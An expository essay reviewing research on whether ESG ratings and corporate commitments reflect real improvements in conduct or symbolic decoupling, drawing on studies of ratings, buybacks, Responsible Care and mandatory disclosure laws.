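In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) tested whether policies and targets are an early sign of better results. Their data cover 7,232 companies around the world from 2003 to 2020. They divided 169 of Refinitiv's ESG metrics into "promised" performance (reporting, policies, activities and targets) and "realised" performance (measured results and controversies).

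They scored companies on each half by comparing them in pairs within the same industry and year. One company beats another if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. Its score is the number of companies it beats minus the number that beat it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. This avoids choosing weights for the metrics. But when there are many metrics, a company rarely does at least as well as another on all of them, so many pairs have no winner.

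The first regression checks which half the commercial ratings follow:

Rating = β₁·Promised + β₂·Realised + controls + error

An increase of one standard deviation in the promised score went with a Refinitiv rating 0.33 standard deviations higher, while the same increase in the realised score went with a rating 0.05 standard deviations lower. Refinitiv builds its ratings from much the same metrics, so some connection with the promised score is automatic. MSCI and FTSE use their own methods, which makes their results more informative. Their ratings also rose with promised performance, but their relationship with realised performance was negative or statistically insignificant, depending on the controls.

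In their second regression, Bams and van der Kroft tested whether companies kept their promises by comparing each company's realised score with its promised score in the same year and in each of the previous 15 years. Overall, companies that had promised more had worse realised performance, even after 15 years. This is some evidence against the objection that ESG policies just need time to work.

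The longest gaps rest on a small part of the data, though. The data run from 2003 to 2020, so only promises made between 2003 and 2005 can have a result 15 years later. Corporate climate policies have changed since then, and the results show signs of this. When Bams and van der Kroft looked at greenhouse gases separately, promises made eight to 15 years earlier were associated with worse performance, but promises from the most recent five years were associated with slightly better performance (0.04 standard deviations). Companies also seemed to follow through on their wastewater management promises. Promises about employee health and safety made no meaningful difference to performance.

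The word "promised" is a bit unfair to some companies, because the category includes activities a company may already carry out, such as safety training. If a company trains everyone and its injury rate stays the same, that is means–ends decoupling, not a broken promise. The controversy metrics still favour companies that attract little press coverage. Bams and van der Kroft reduce this bias by adjusting for size but acknowledge that they can't remove it completely. The MIT Center for Real Estate circulated an earlier version of their paper in November 2022 and noted that its working papers had not been peer reviewed.

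### The raters' reply

Commercial raters have a good answer to much of this evidence: they were instead trying to measure the risk that environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues pose to a company. MSCI says that one goal of its ratings is to measure a company's resilience to these risks. Sustainalytics measures how far ESG issues put a company's economic value at risk. According to Tayan, most ESG raters have adopted this aim. MSCI's chief executive conceded to Bloomberg Businessweek that ordinary investors don't understand that his ratings measure the risk the world poses to a company.

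A company can do serious harm and still deserve a high rating if the rating measures financial risk to shareholders. For example, a drinks company might pump so much groundwater that neighbouring farmers' wells run dry, but its shareholders face little risk if it has secure legal rights to the water and could easily move production elsewhere. A seed company that harms nobody could deserve a low rating if one drought would bankrupt it. There is no reason to expect such ratings to match a list of harms closely.

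Some of the outcome measures also look irrelevant if a rating is meant to measure financial risk. Raghunandan and Rajgopal report that the median penalty for breaking labour regulations was less than $20,000, which is trivial for the large companies in their sample. They saw this as an advantage, because an investor who noticed such violations would probably care about conduct itself. But a rater of financial risk would be right to give the violations little weight. Such a rater could also reasonably reward a company for planning for a future carbon tax, even if its emissions had not yet fallen.

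Share prices offer some support for this view. Delmas and colleagues found that companies scoring one standard deviation higher on the process dimension had a market value about 6% higher relative to the cost of replacing their assets. The outcome dimension had no significant relationship with value. Investors may have recognised good management, but Delmas and colleagues suspect that they rewarded well-advertised paperwork.

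The reply is a better defense of the raters than of the funds that use their scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample and found that 22 cited ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a company without mentioning the financial consequences. People who bought those funds to support better conduct had reason to complain, even if the rater had measured financial risk perfectly.

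It is far from clear that the raters measure it well, and Tayan's review finds the evidence mixed. Dunn, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski found that shares in the companies MSCI rated lowest were up to 15% more volatile than shares in those it rated highest, and that the ratings modestly predicted future risk. Demers and colleagues found that ESG ratings did not help predict how companies would perform at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. MSCI and Sustainalytics have similar aims, but the correlations between their environmental, social and governance scores were only 0.11, 0.18 and −0.02.

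Governance ratings offer a cleaner test, because some of the firms selling them claimed to predict financial trouble. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest, said its ratings could have helped investors avoid huge losses at Enron and WorldCom. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008; journal version 2010) compared four commercial ratings for 2005 with later accounting restatements, shareholder lawsuits and financial performance.

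Three of the ratings had a "very modest" ability to predict restatements, and two of these predicted lawsuits about as well. The rating from ISS predicted virtually nothing. ISS said that it ran more than 4,000 statistical tests to link governance practices with risk and performance. With that many tests, about 200 would look significant at the 5% level even if none of the practices mattered, and a model built on those chance results would fail on new data.

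The test's short follow-up ended in 2007, according to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008), so it missed the financial crisis, when a bad board might have mattered most. Guest and Nerino (2019) offer some evidence on the other side. They found that share prices fell by 1.14% over the three days around an ISS downgrade, and they take this as a sign that the ratings contain independent information about governance. But prices could also fall because investors believe the ratings, whether or not that belief is justified.

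The raters' reply doesn't affect the contrast between KLD's concerns and strengths, which is about which items predict environmental harm, whatever a rater hopes to measure. It also doesn't affect the finding that promises were rarely followed by better results. That finding is a problem even for raters of financial risk, who give credit for policies on the assumption that they make expensive accidents and scandals less likely. The weak correlation between ESG scores and compliance or emissions is still a warning to anyone who uses the scores to judge conduct, but it doesn't show that MSCI or Sustainalytics made a mistake by their own standards.

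### Differences between firms and changes within one

Nearly all this evidence compares the levels of different companies' scores. It says little about whether any one company's rise was symbolic.

Suppose rated companies average three injuries per million hours worked, and injury rates are unrelated to scores. A mining company raises its score from 50 to 70 by installing safer equipment and publishing a safety policy, and its injury rate falls from eight to five. Although the company became safer, in a comparison of levels it would count as evidence against the scores, because it has a good score and an injury rate well above average. An insurance company with almost no injuries could gain the same 20 points just by publishing a policy, and in the same comparison it would count as evidence for the scores.

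Some of the regressions by Bams and van der Kroft come closer to answering the question because they compare each company with its own average over time. But they still produce one average result for thousands of companies, so they can't show which companies' gains were symbolic. To find that out, a researcher would have to track the same company's score and outcomes before and after its score rose, alongside those of similar companies whose scores didn't change.

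## How often score gains are symbolic

With before-and-after records for every company whose score rose, a researcher could count how many of the gains were symbolic, but those records are hard to get.

### What a rate would require

Symbolic rate = companies whose score rose without a matching improvement in outcomes ÷ all companies whose score rose

Even the denominator of this fraction is hard to count. The researcher has to set a minimum rise, since a drift of half a point is not much of a gain, and exclude rises the company did not cause. MSCI grades companies relative to others in their industry, so a company's rating can go up because its competitors got worse. MIT Sloan also describes evidence that MSCI's adjustments tracked rival raters' scores at the time.

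The researcher then needs an outcome for each company that matches the points it gained. If a company gained points for a policy on working hours, the outcome should be hours worked, not carbon emissions. The researcher also needs comparison companies and a time limit. If the limit were one year, the researcher would count many slow but real improvements as symbolic. Over 15 years, new managers, new laws and other causes unrelated to the score would also affect the outcome.

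A less obvious problem is that random variation can make symbolic gains look real. Suppose 100 companies raise their scores through paperwork alone, and a researcher calls a gain real if the company's injury rate then improves by more than the typical amount for similar companies. Because injury rates vary from year to year, about half of the companies would pass this test by chance. The researcher would then report that about 50% of the gains were symbolic, when all of them were.

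A researcher can use the comparison companies to make a rough correction. Suppose 60% of the companies with higher scores pass the test, against 50% of those whose scores stayed the same. Let f be the share of gains that are real, and assume that companies with real gains always pass and the others pass half the time. Then f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.6, so f = 0.2, and 80% of the gains are symbolic. The researcher still wouldn't know which companies' gains were real.

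None of the studies discussed so far reports how often score gains are symbolic, either for one index or across several. The closest evidence comes from research on what companies do after a rater changes their rating and on whether they carry out announced commitments.

### After an upgrade or a downgrade

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, studied what American companies did after MSCI changed their ratings. Their data cover 3,665 listed companies and 4,679 rating changes, 2,546 of them upgrades, between February 2013 and September 2020. They followed each company for two years after a change and used fixed effects for each company and period.

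These companies had some reason to care about their ratings. Funds with an explicit ESG strategy owned 17.1% more of a company two years after an upgrade than just before it, and 13.1% less two years after a downgrade. Shares in downgraded companies also returned 2.37% less than expected over the following year. Bams and van der Kroft argue that investors' preference for highly rated companies affects the cost of capital, which gives companies an incentive to inflate their ratings. But in September 2020, the ESG funds owned less than 0.2% of the total assets in the sample.

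Companies' capital spending didn't change significantly in the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade. This is only indirect evidence about conduct, because Berg, Heeb and Kölbel used capital spending to test whether cheaper capital helps green companies grow faster. Replacing an old boiler with a clean one may cost about as much as replacing it with another dirty one, and shortening shifts requires no capital spending.

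Their test of management practices bears more directly on whether score gains are symbolic. MSCI scores how well a company manages each of 37 issues, separately from how exposed the company is to them. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel averaged these management scores separately for environmental, social and governance practices. Environmental practices showed no consistent response to rating changes. Social practices declined after downgrades, but they had already been declining. Only governance practices seemed to respond, improving after downgrades and worsening after upgrades.

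The average scores just before and just after the rating changes are also informative.

| Management score (0 to 10) | Before upgrade | After upgrade | Before downgrade | After downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3.40 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| Social | 3.23 | 3.61 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| Governance | 5.45 | 6.19 | 5.15 | 5.22 |

The governance score rose by 0.74 points around an upgrade, and the environmental score by only 0.22. The scores barely moved around a downgrade, and two of the three rose slightly. Many downgrades may therefore have had little to do with a sudden decline in management. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel explain that a rating can also change because MSCI revises its view of a company's exposure or of an issue's financial importance, or because other companies in the industry improve.

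This is roughly what we would expect from symbolic adjustment, because governance is probably the cheapest of the three to improve. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found a similar pattern at Sustainalytics, where same-month score increases were largest on items such as having a policy. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggest that ESG investing encourages companies to pick "low-hanging fruit", and that managers may pay less attention to governance once they have the upgrade they wanted.

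But ordinary fluctuation could produce a similar pattern. MSCI is more likely to upgrade a company when its governance score is unusually high, and an unusually high score tends to fall back. Governance scores also declined in the year before downgrades, so some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel treat the reversal as support for a causal effect, but concede that the management scores and the ratings partly overlap.

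The management scores are also MSCI's opinions of how companies are run, and they can't replace figures on injuries or emissions. If a board really became more independent after a downgrade, that was a change in conduct, even if an easy one. And if MSCI was slow to notice better environmental management, the scores would not reflect it, although two years should be long enough for most of it to show up.

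The study also starts measuring outcomes too late to calculate a rate of symbolic upgrades. Suppose a company spends three years making its factories safer and then earns an upgrade. If it makes no further progress, its upgrade will look symbolic even though the company earned it. To count symbolic upgrades, a researcher would have to look at outcomes from before the rating changed as well as after.

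### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

When a company gains points by publishing a commitment, a researcher can check whether the company kept it. If it didn't, the gain was probably symbolic. The gain may be symbolic even if the company kept the commitment, because the promised practice might not work. The share of commitments that companies fail to keep is therefore roughly a minimum for the share of gains that are symbolic.

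Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, ran this check on share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by purchasing its own shares. The board approves a written plan with the number of shares to buy and the reasons for buying them, and the company announces it. The plan doesn't include a schedule, and the company may end up buying only a few shares or none.

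Buybacks have little to do with social responsibility, but they are a good test of decoupling because researchers can count the shares a company bought after adopting a plan. In the 1980s, institutional investors were pressing companies to show that executives answered to shareholders, and a buyback plan was one accepted way to do so. Share prices usually rose when a company adopted a plan, so companies were rewarded before they had bought any shares.

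The 412 large and medium-sized American companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac found that over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year.

Companies probably bought a bit less than half of the shares they had announced, even though the average was only 9% a year. If a company buys 9% of the remaining shares every year for five years, it ends up with 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38% of the total. If it buys 9% of the original number each year, it ends up with 45%. Another average in the paper, for plans adopted over the previous ten years, implies that companies bought about 43% of the shares. The averages don't show how many companies bought nothing.

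Westphal and Zajac do report a true rate for another policy. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many companies adopted long-term incentive plans, ostensibly to tie chief executives' pay more closely to company performance. They had found in earlier work that companies never granted any shares under 54% of these plans.

Some of this decoupling looks deliberate. Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example from having appointed many of the directors or chairing the board. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had neglected their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac think executives learned from these contacts that an unused plan could satisfy investors and leave the cash under their control.

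But the effects are small. A one-point increase in the index of chief executives' power, about one standard deviation, was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of the plan that a company carried out each year. Even if the theory is right, power over the board accounts for only a little of the gap between announced and actual buybacks.

Companies may also have had ordinary reasons to stop buying back shares. Westphal and Zajac mention lawsuits, price wars and unexpected research projects, and argue that these events are random, so they can't explain why powerful chief executives carry out less of their plans. That is a fair defense of their theory, but it doesn't help calculate how often the plans were symbolic, because a company that halted its buyback to pay for a lawsuit looks the same in the data as one that never intended to buy.

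Decoupling can also change over time. From January 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report their actual repurchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. An estimate of decoupling from the 1980s would probably have been too high 20 years later, even for the same policy in the same country.

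### Commitments followed through to pollution

Counting shares can show whether a company did what it announced, but a chemical company could follow an environmental code faithfully and pollute as much as before. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), therefore examined pollution directly. They studied Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust.

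Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not pollution levels. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

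Enforcement was weak. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox used the toxic releases that facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.

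From these figures they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year and compared it with what the facility actually released:

Relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for a facility of that size, industry and year

They then standardised the differences and combined them into a score for each company. The score improves when a company becomes cleaner relative to others in the same business.

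King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for how dirty each company was at the start. Members should have had an advantage without that adjustment, because companies with high emissions for their industry were more likely to be members, and companies that started out dirty generally improved faster, perhaps because they still had cheap reductions to make.

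A second set of models compared each company with itself over time and showed no significant effect of membership. These estimates used much less information because they depended on the minority of companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox conclude that the programme probably did not speed up its members' improvement, and they are cautious about claiming that it slowed that improvement.

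Members probably did pollute less after adopting the code, since the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Anyone who looked only at members might have credited the code for the decline. The commitment looks symbolic only when members are compared with non-members.

The comparison could also understate Responsible Care's effect. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it, which then had to clean up. In that case the programme did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would make it look ineffective, because the extra cuts came from non-members.

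King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were in 1990 and leave them with fewer easy reductions to make. The study measured only toxic releases, so it would have missed progress on worker safety or emergency planning, which other codes covered.

The results describe the programme's early years. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The research may have contributed to later changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

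Greenhouse gas reporting is a similar case. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies could report emissions reductions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared these reported reductions with companies' actual emissions. They found that participants reported selectively, which let them claim reductions while their emissions increased. Companies that didn't take part reduced their emissions more.

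A company can raise its score without improving its conduct or reporting anything false. Suppose a power company saves one million tonnes of carbon dioxide by upgrading one plant and emits three million more by running another plant harder. It can truthfully report a reduction of one million tonnes, although its total has risen by two million. An index that gave marks for reported reductions would reward it.

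Companies chose whether to take part in the registry, and those with rising emissions may have had more reason to look active, so the difference between participants and non-participants doesn't necessarily mean that the registry discouraged real cuts. Emissions disclosure can still be useful. Tomar (2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after disclosure under a mandatory American programme.

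### Why the results cannot be averaged

| Study | Denominator | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg, Heeb and Kölbel | 4,679 MSCI rating changes in a sample of 3,665 companies | Capital spending and MSCI's management scores over two years | No significant change in spending; practices responded only in governance |
| Westphal and Zajac, buybacks | 544 plans, each followed for five years | Shares bought as a share of those available | 9% a year on average |
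| Westphal and Zajac, incentive plans | Long-term incentive plans that companies had adopted | Whether the company granted any shares | 54% of plans granted none |
| King and Lenox | About 1,500 chemical companies, 130 to 160 of them members | Toxicity-weighted releases | Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly |
| Kim and Lyon | Participants in the registry, compared with non-participants | Actual emissions against reported reductions | Participants reported reductions while emissions rose; non-participants cut more |

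The incentive plan result is the percentage of plans that went unused (54%), while the buyback result is the percentage of available shares that companies left unbought each year (91%). Only the first is a percentage of policies, so the average of the two, 72.5%, has no meaningful interpretation.

The other three studies report average changes or differences between groups, and we can't convert an average into a rate without knowing how much companies varied. If Responsible Care members improved exactly as fast as non-members, the programme may have had no effect on any of them, making every commitment symbolic. Alternatively, a third of members may have improved a lot because of it, while another third relaxed because membership protected their reputations, and the rest carried on as before. The average would be the same, but only two-thirds of the commitments would be symbolic. This second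 case is plausible, since King and Lenox took the possibility of such free-riding seriously.

The studies also define failure differently. A company that granted its chief executive shares under an incentive plan counts as having carried out the plan, even if he then ran the company no better. By the standard that King and Lenox applied to chemical companies, that plan would have failed. A test based on results, like theirs, detects both plans that were never carried out and plans that were carried out but didn't work, but it can't distinguish between these two kinds of decoupling.

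Even the 54% is a poor guide to responsibility scores. Incentive plans threatened the pay of the people who had to carry them out, so companies may have neglected them more often than they would neglect a recycling policy. But companies may also find it easier to neglect promises that nobody can check. Anyone can see in a company's filings whether it granted shares, while very few outsiders can check working hours at a supplier's factory. It's hard to say which difference matters more, so the rate for responsibility scores could be well above or well below 54%.

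## When scores and disclosure do change conduct

Some score gains reflect real changes in conduct, though nobody knows what share. Some companies polluted less after a rater began grading them, and others had fewer injuries after a law required them to report their safety records to investors.

### Being rated for the first time

The effect of ratings is easiest to test when a rater starts covering companies that didn't ask for it. KLD did this in 2001, when it began rating every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed American firms. In 2003 it added the 2,000 smaller firms in the Russell 2000. KLD chose the new companies by size, so a company's existing plans to improve its conduct could not have been the reason it was rated.

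Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used KLD's expansion of its ratings to study several hundred firms. Newly rated firms that received poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than both firms with better ratings and firms that KLD did not rate. The firms that improved most were in heavily regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve.

This is good evidence that ratings can do more than produce paperwork, though KLD's ratings may not have caused all of the improvement. Poorly rated firms tend to be dirty, and King and Lenox found that dirty chemical companies generally improved faster than clean ones. Some of these firms would probably have caught up anyway.

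Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied the same expansion using 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They also found that poorly rated firms cut their emissions more than unrated ones. But firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings seem to have cut theirs at least as much as the poorly rated firms, which conflicts with the earlier result. If so, firms may be responding more to being watched than to the embarrassment of a poor rating.

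### The effect of rated peers

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know how KLD's ratings of a firm's competitors affect that firm. They expected a firm with rated peers to pollute less for several reasons. Customers and investors could more easily switch to a better-rated rival, managers could see whom to copy, and the industry might come to expect lower emissions. Even an unrated firm might act early if it expected KLD to rate it soon.

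They identified each firm's peers by comparing how companies described their products in their annual filings. They then estimated, in simplified form:

ln(Emissionsᵢₜ + 1) = β·Peersᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ·(Peersᵢ,ₜ₋₁ × own rating) + own rating + controls + firm + time trend + error

Here Peers is the percentage of a firm's peers that KLD had rated by the previous year. The firm term compares each company with itself over time. A fuller version controls for the size of the peers and whether their emissions were falling, since a new technology could make a whole industry cleaner regardless of KLD's ratings.

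For unrated firms, the coefficient was −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. For poorly rated firms, it was −0.160, so each extra percentage point in the share of peers that were rated was associated with about 15% lower emissions (1 − e^−0.160). For firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings, each extra point was associated with about 9% lower emissions.

These percentages are too large to believe. They imply that a poorly rated firm would cut its emissions by 80% if the share of its peers with ratings rose by ten percentage points. The logarithmic scale is probably the reason. A firm that goes from 100,000 pounds of emissions to zero moves down 11.5 units on this scale, while a firm that cuts its emissions by 20% moves down only 0.22. One firm that stops reporting emissions therefore counts as much as about 50 firms that each make a 20% cut. The study provides stronger evidence that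 rated peers affect a firm's emissions than it does for the size of the effect.

Sharkey and Bromley also found that poorly rated firms polluted less as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in industries with heavy regulation or strong competition. Unrated firms did the same only in heavily regulated industries.

This last result lends some support to King and Lenox's suggestion that Responsible Care might have pushed non-members to clean up. Comparisons of rated with unrated firms could likewise understate the effect of ratings, because the unrated firms may improve too.

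Sharkey and Bromley give two arguments against the possibility that firms were gaming the figures. The first is that gaming would have produced better ratings without lower emissions, but emissions fell, and so did the share of rated firms with good ratings, from 11.5% in 2001 to 4.7% in 2004. The drop in that share is weaker evidence than it seems, because KLD added smaller firms in 2003, which changed the mix. The second argument, that American law requires firms to report toxic emissions and sets fines for misreporting, is stronger.

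Firms could also plausibly act within a year or two. Some of the reductions companies have reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed little new equipment. One electronics firm cut its lead emissions by replacing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals firm had supervisors check for leaks every four hours.

A first public rating is a much bigger event for a company than an extra percentage point of weight on one criterion among dozens. A company could easily respond to a first rating with better maintenance and to a small weight change with a new policy document. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Cornaggia and Cornaggia, who found almost no link between Sustainalytics' changes in weights and toxic releases.

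### Publishing results instead of policies

A company can earn full marks for a policy by publishing it once. If it has to publish its injury rate every year, a good rate one year earns it no credit the next, and readers can compare its rate with those of competitors. To improve the published rate, the company must become safer, misreport, or move the dangerous work to people whose injuries it doesn't have to count.

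Three studies of disclosure laws test whether published results change conduct. They use a difference-in-differences design:

Effect = (change at firms under the law) − (change at comparison firms)

If injuries fell by 20% at mines under a new law and by 10% at other mines, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of roughly 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

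The mining study concerns a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, that Congress added after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports, and to tell investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The government's mine safety agency already published all this on its website, but few people went there, and adding up the records of every mine a company owned was awkward.

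*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016 working paper; journal version 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the law, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison mines. Coal mines also became less productive, which purely cosmetic changes would not have caused. The lost productivity added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

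The injury result is more convincing than the citation result. Inspectors might have gone easier on companies that now had to publish their citations, although there was no rise in the less serious citations that companies could leave out. Injuries fell even though the law focused on citations and, apart from deaths, did not make companies publish injuries in their financial reports.

Christensen and colleagues checked whether public anger after the disaster might have fallen harder on companies with outside shareholders. They looked at a 2006 safety law, which followed similar disasters but applied to all mines, and found that companies with and without outside shareholders had reacted to it in the same way. They also found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company told investors about an imminent danger, and that mutual funds, especially socially responsible ones, cut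 their holdings.

The United Kingdom's carbon disclosure law offers a similar test. From 2013, it required listed companies incorporated in the country to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Emissions figures for individual plants were already public under the European Union's emissions trading system, so the law mostly saved readers from having to work out which company owned each plant.

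Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, traced those plants to their owners for 2009–2018. British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies from other European countries. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so shrinking production doesn't explain the result. Profit margins did not change significantly. More than two-thirds of the British companies already answered CDP's voluntary questionnaire, which suggests that requiring an emissions figure in the annual report had an effect beyond that of voluntary disclosure.

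The data are unusually good, because independent verifiers checked each plant's figures before and after the law. But they cover only direct emissions in Europe. A company that shut its own generator and bought electricity instead would appear to have cut its emissions, and Downar and colleagues can't rule out that some firms moved emissions outside Europe. Britain also charged power producers extra for their carbon during this period, which gave them another reason to cut.

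The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 working paper with the same title, Downar and colleagues estimated a cut of 14–18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law, using companies' voluntary emissions reports to CDP and estimates from data firms. The 8% figure rests on better data and is probably the safest estimate.

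The American programme that Tomar studied is useful because it separated measurement from publication. More than 6,200 facilities, responsible for roughly half of American emissions, began measuring their greenhouse gases in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. Tomar compared the facilities with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. The 7.9% fall in the American facilities' emissions came after publication. Their emissions did not fall significantly while they reported them only to the EPA, although Tomar had to estimate emissions before 2010 to test this.

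Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Facilities seem to have used the data to compare themselves with one another. Those that emitted more carbon per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared only with figures that managers could see at the time, not with newer ones that the EPA had yet to publish, which makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation. The cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies were worried about future laws. The facilities certified their own figures, and the EPA had not yet punished anyone for a false report, so some of the reported fall may reflect misreporting rather than lower emissions.

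All three laws led to worthwhile but modest improvements of around 10%. None of them involved a score, so they don't prove that adding outcome items to an index would have the same effect. Companies can ignore an index much more easily than a law. The studies also don't compare the effects of publishing results and publishing policies in the same firms, and the British law required other new disclosures, including on human rights and diversity. Still, these improvements contrast sharply with the case of the Korean compensation committees.

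### How a policy adopted for show can become real

Most of the policies that earn points are voluntary and contain no results. They can still slowly change a company, because someone has to administer them and outsiders can read them.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that officially adopted new rules for allocating money while its managers kept deciding much as before. To keep up the appearance, the agency needed staff who understood the new rules, and the people it hired had been trained to believe in such rules. As these recruits grew in number and influence, the agency began to use the rules in earnest.

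The clothing company with a code of conduct for its suppliers could change in the same way. It might hire a former factory inspector who cares about working hours because she is the best candidate to answer raters' questions about the code. Five years later she could be running a department of ten and have a say in which factories get orders, even though nobody at the company ever decided to take the code seriously.

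Outsiders can have a similar effect. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of projects such as dams and pipelines before lending. They argue that a bank may sign up largely for appearances and then find it hard to back out, because campaigners can quote its own words when it finances a harmful project and its staff gradually come to treat the standard as part of their job. People's accounts of growing commitment are, however, weaker evidence than a record of loans the bank refused.

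In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen (not the Christensen who studied mines), Morsing and Thyssen defend the gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do. They argue that when a company announces an ideal it doesn't yet meet, employees and critics can demand that it do so. They warn that if the public treats every such gap as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do.

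These arguments are in some tension. A bank can be trapped by its words only if hypocrisy harms it, while ambitious talk depends on an audience that forgives a gap between words and conduct. Both can be true if the audience is patient at first and becomes less so when nothing improves. A target with a date helps because everyone then knows how long to be patient.

These works explain how empty words can become real, but they don't show how often this happens. Tilcsik studied one agency, and large dams attract far more campaigners than most corporate policies do. In broader data, Bams and van der Kroft found that companies that promised more tended to have worse results, even 15 years later. If creeping commitment were the usual outcome, those averages should have been better.

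### When a company can rewrite the promise or break it unseen

A simple model shows where the argument about hypocrisy might fail. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company C, and breaking it costs H if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p. The company can also rewrite the promise, which costs R because it raises awkward questions. A company that cares only about money will choose the smallest of C, pH and R.

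In an invented example, a company would spend $5 million to keep a promise and lose $30 million if outsiders noticed a breach. If the chance of their noticing is 50%, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $15 million, so the company keeps it. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $3 million, so the company breaks it. If the company can reword the promise for $1 million, it will do that in either case.

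The evidence mostly supports the idea that visibility changes conduct. Tomar detected a cut in emissions only after publication, and companies completed more of their share buybacks once they had to report them every quarter. But visibility isn't enough if nobody objects, as with the long-term incentive plans that went unused.

There is less evidence about companies rewriting their commitments. Responsible Care let each chemical company set its own pollution target, so companies had little need to rewrite anything. A bank that has signed the Equator Principles can leave, but it can't reword the text alone. When the banks revised the principles together in 2006, they made them stricter, lowering the threshold for covered projects from $50 million to $10 million. A law can also discourage breaches without preventing revision. For example, California requires large AI developers to follow their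 published safety frameworks but lets them change the text.

The model leaves out employees, who can see breaches that outsiders can't. Some will object even if the company would never be caught, so Tilcsik's route to change is the most promising for conduct that is hard to observe. But managers who can rewrite a policy can usually shrink the department that runs it too. The former factory inspector can protect the code much better if buyers need her signature than if she only writes the annual report.

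### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Could outsiders see the result? | Could a firm choose easier terms? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Yes, in financial reports | No | Injuries fell by 13% |
| British carbon reporting | Yes, in annual reports | No | Emissions fell by about 8% |
| American carbon data before publication | No | No | No significant change |
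| American carbon data after publication | Yes, facility by facility | No | Emissions fell by 7.9% |
| Responsible Care's early years | Emissions yes, compliance no | Yes, each firm set its own target | Members improved no faster than others |
| Long-term incentive plans | Yes, in company filings | Yes, the board decided whether to grant shares | Companies left 54% unused |

In every case where conduct improved, the company had to publish a specific result regularly and couldn't choose easier terms, and somebody had a use for the figure. At the mines it was probably investors, while at the American facilities it seems to have been managers who wanted to compare themselves with their peers and were worried about future laws. Published figures can therefore change conduct without provoking a public outcry.

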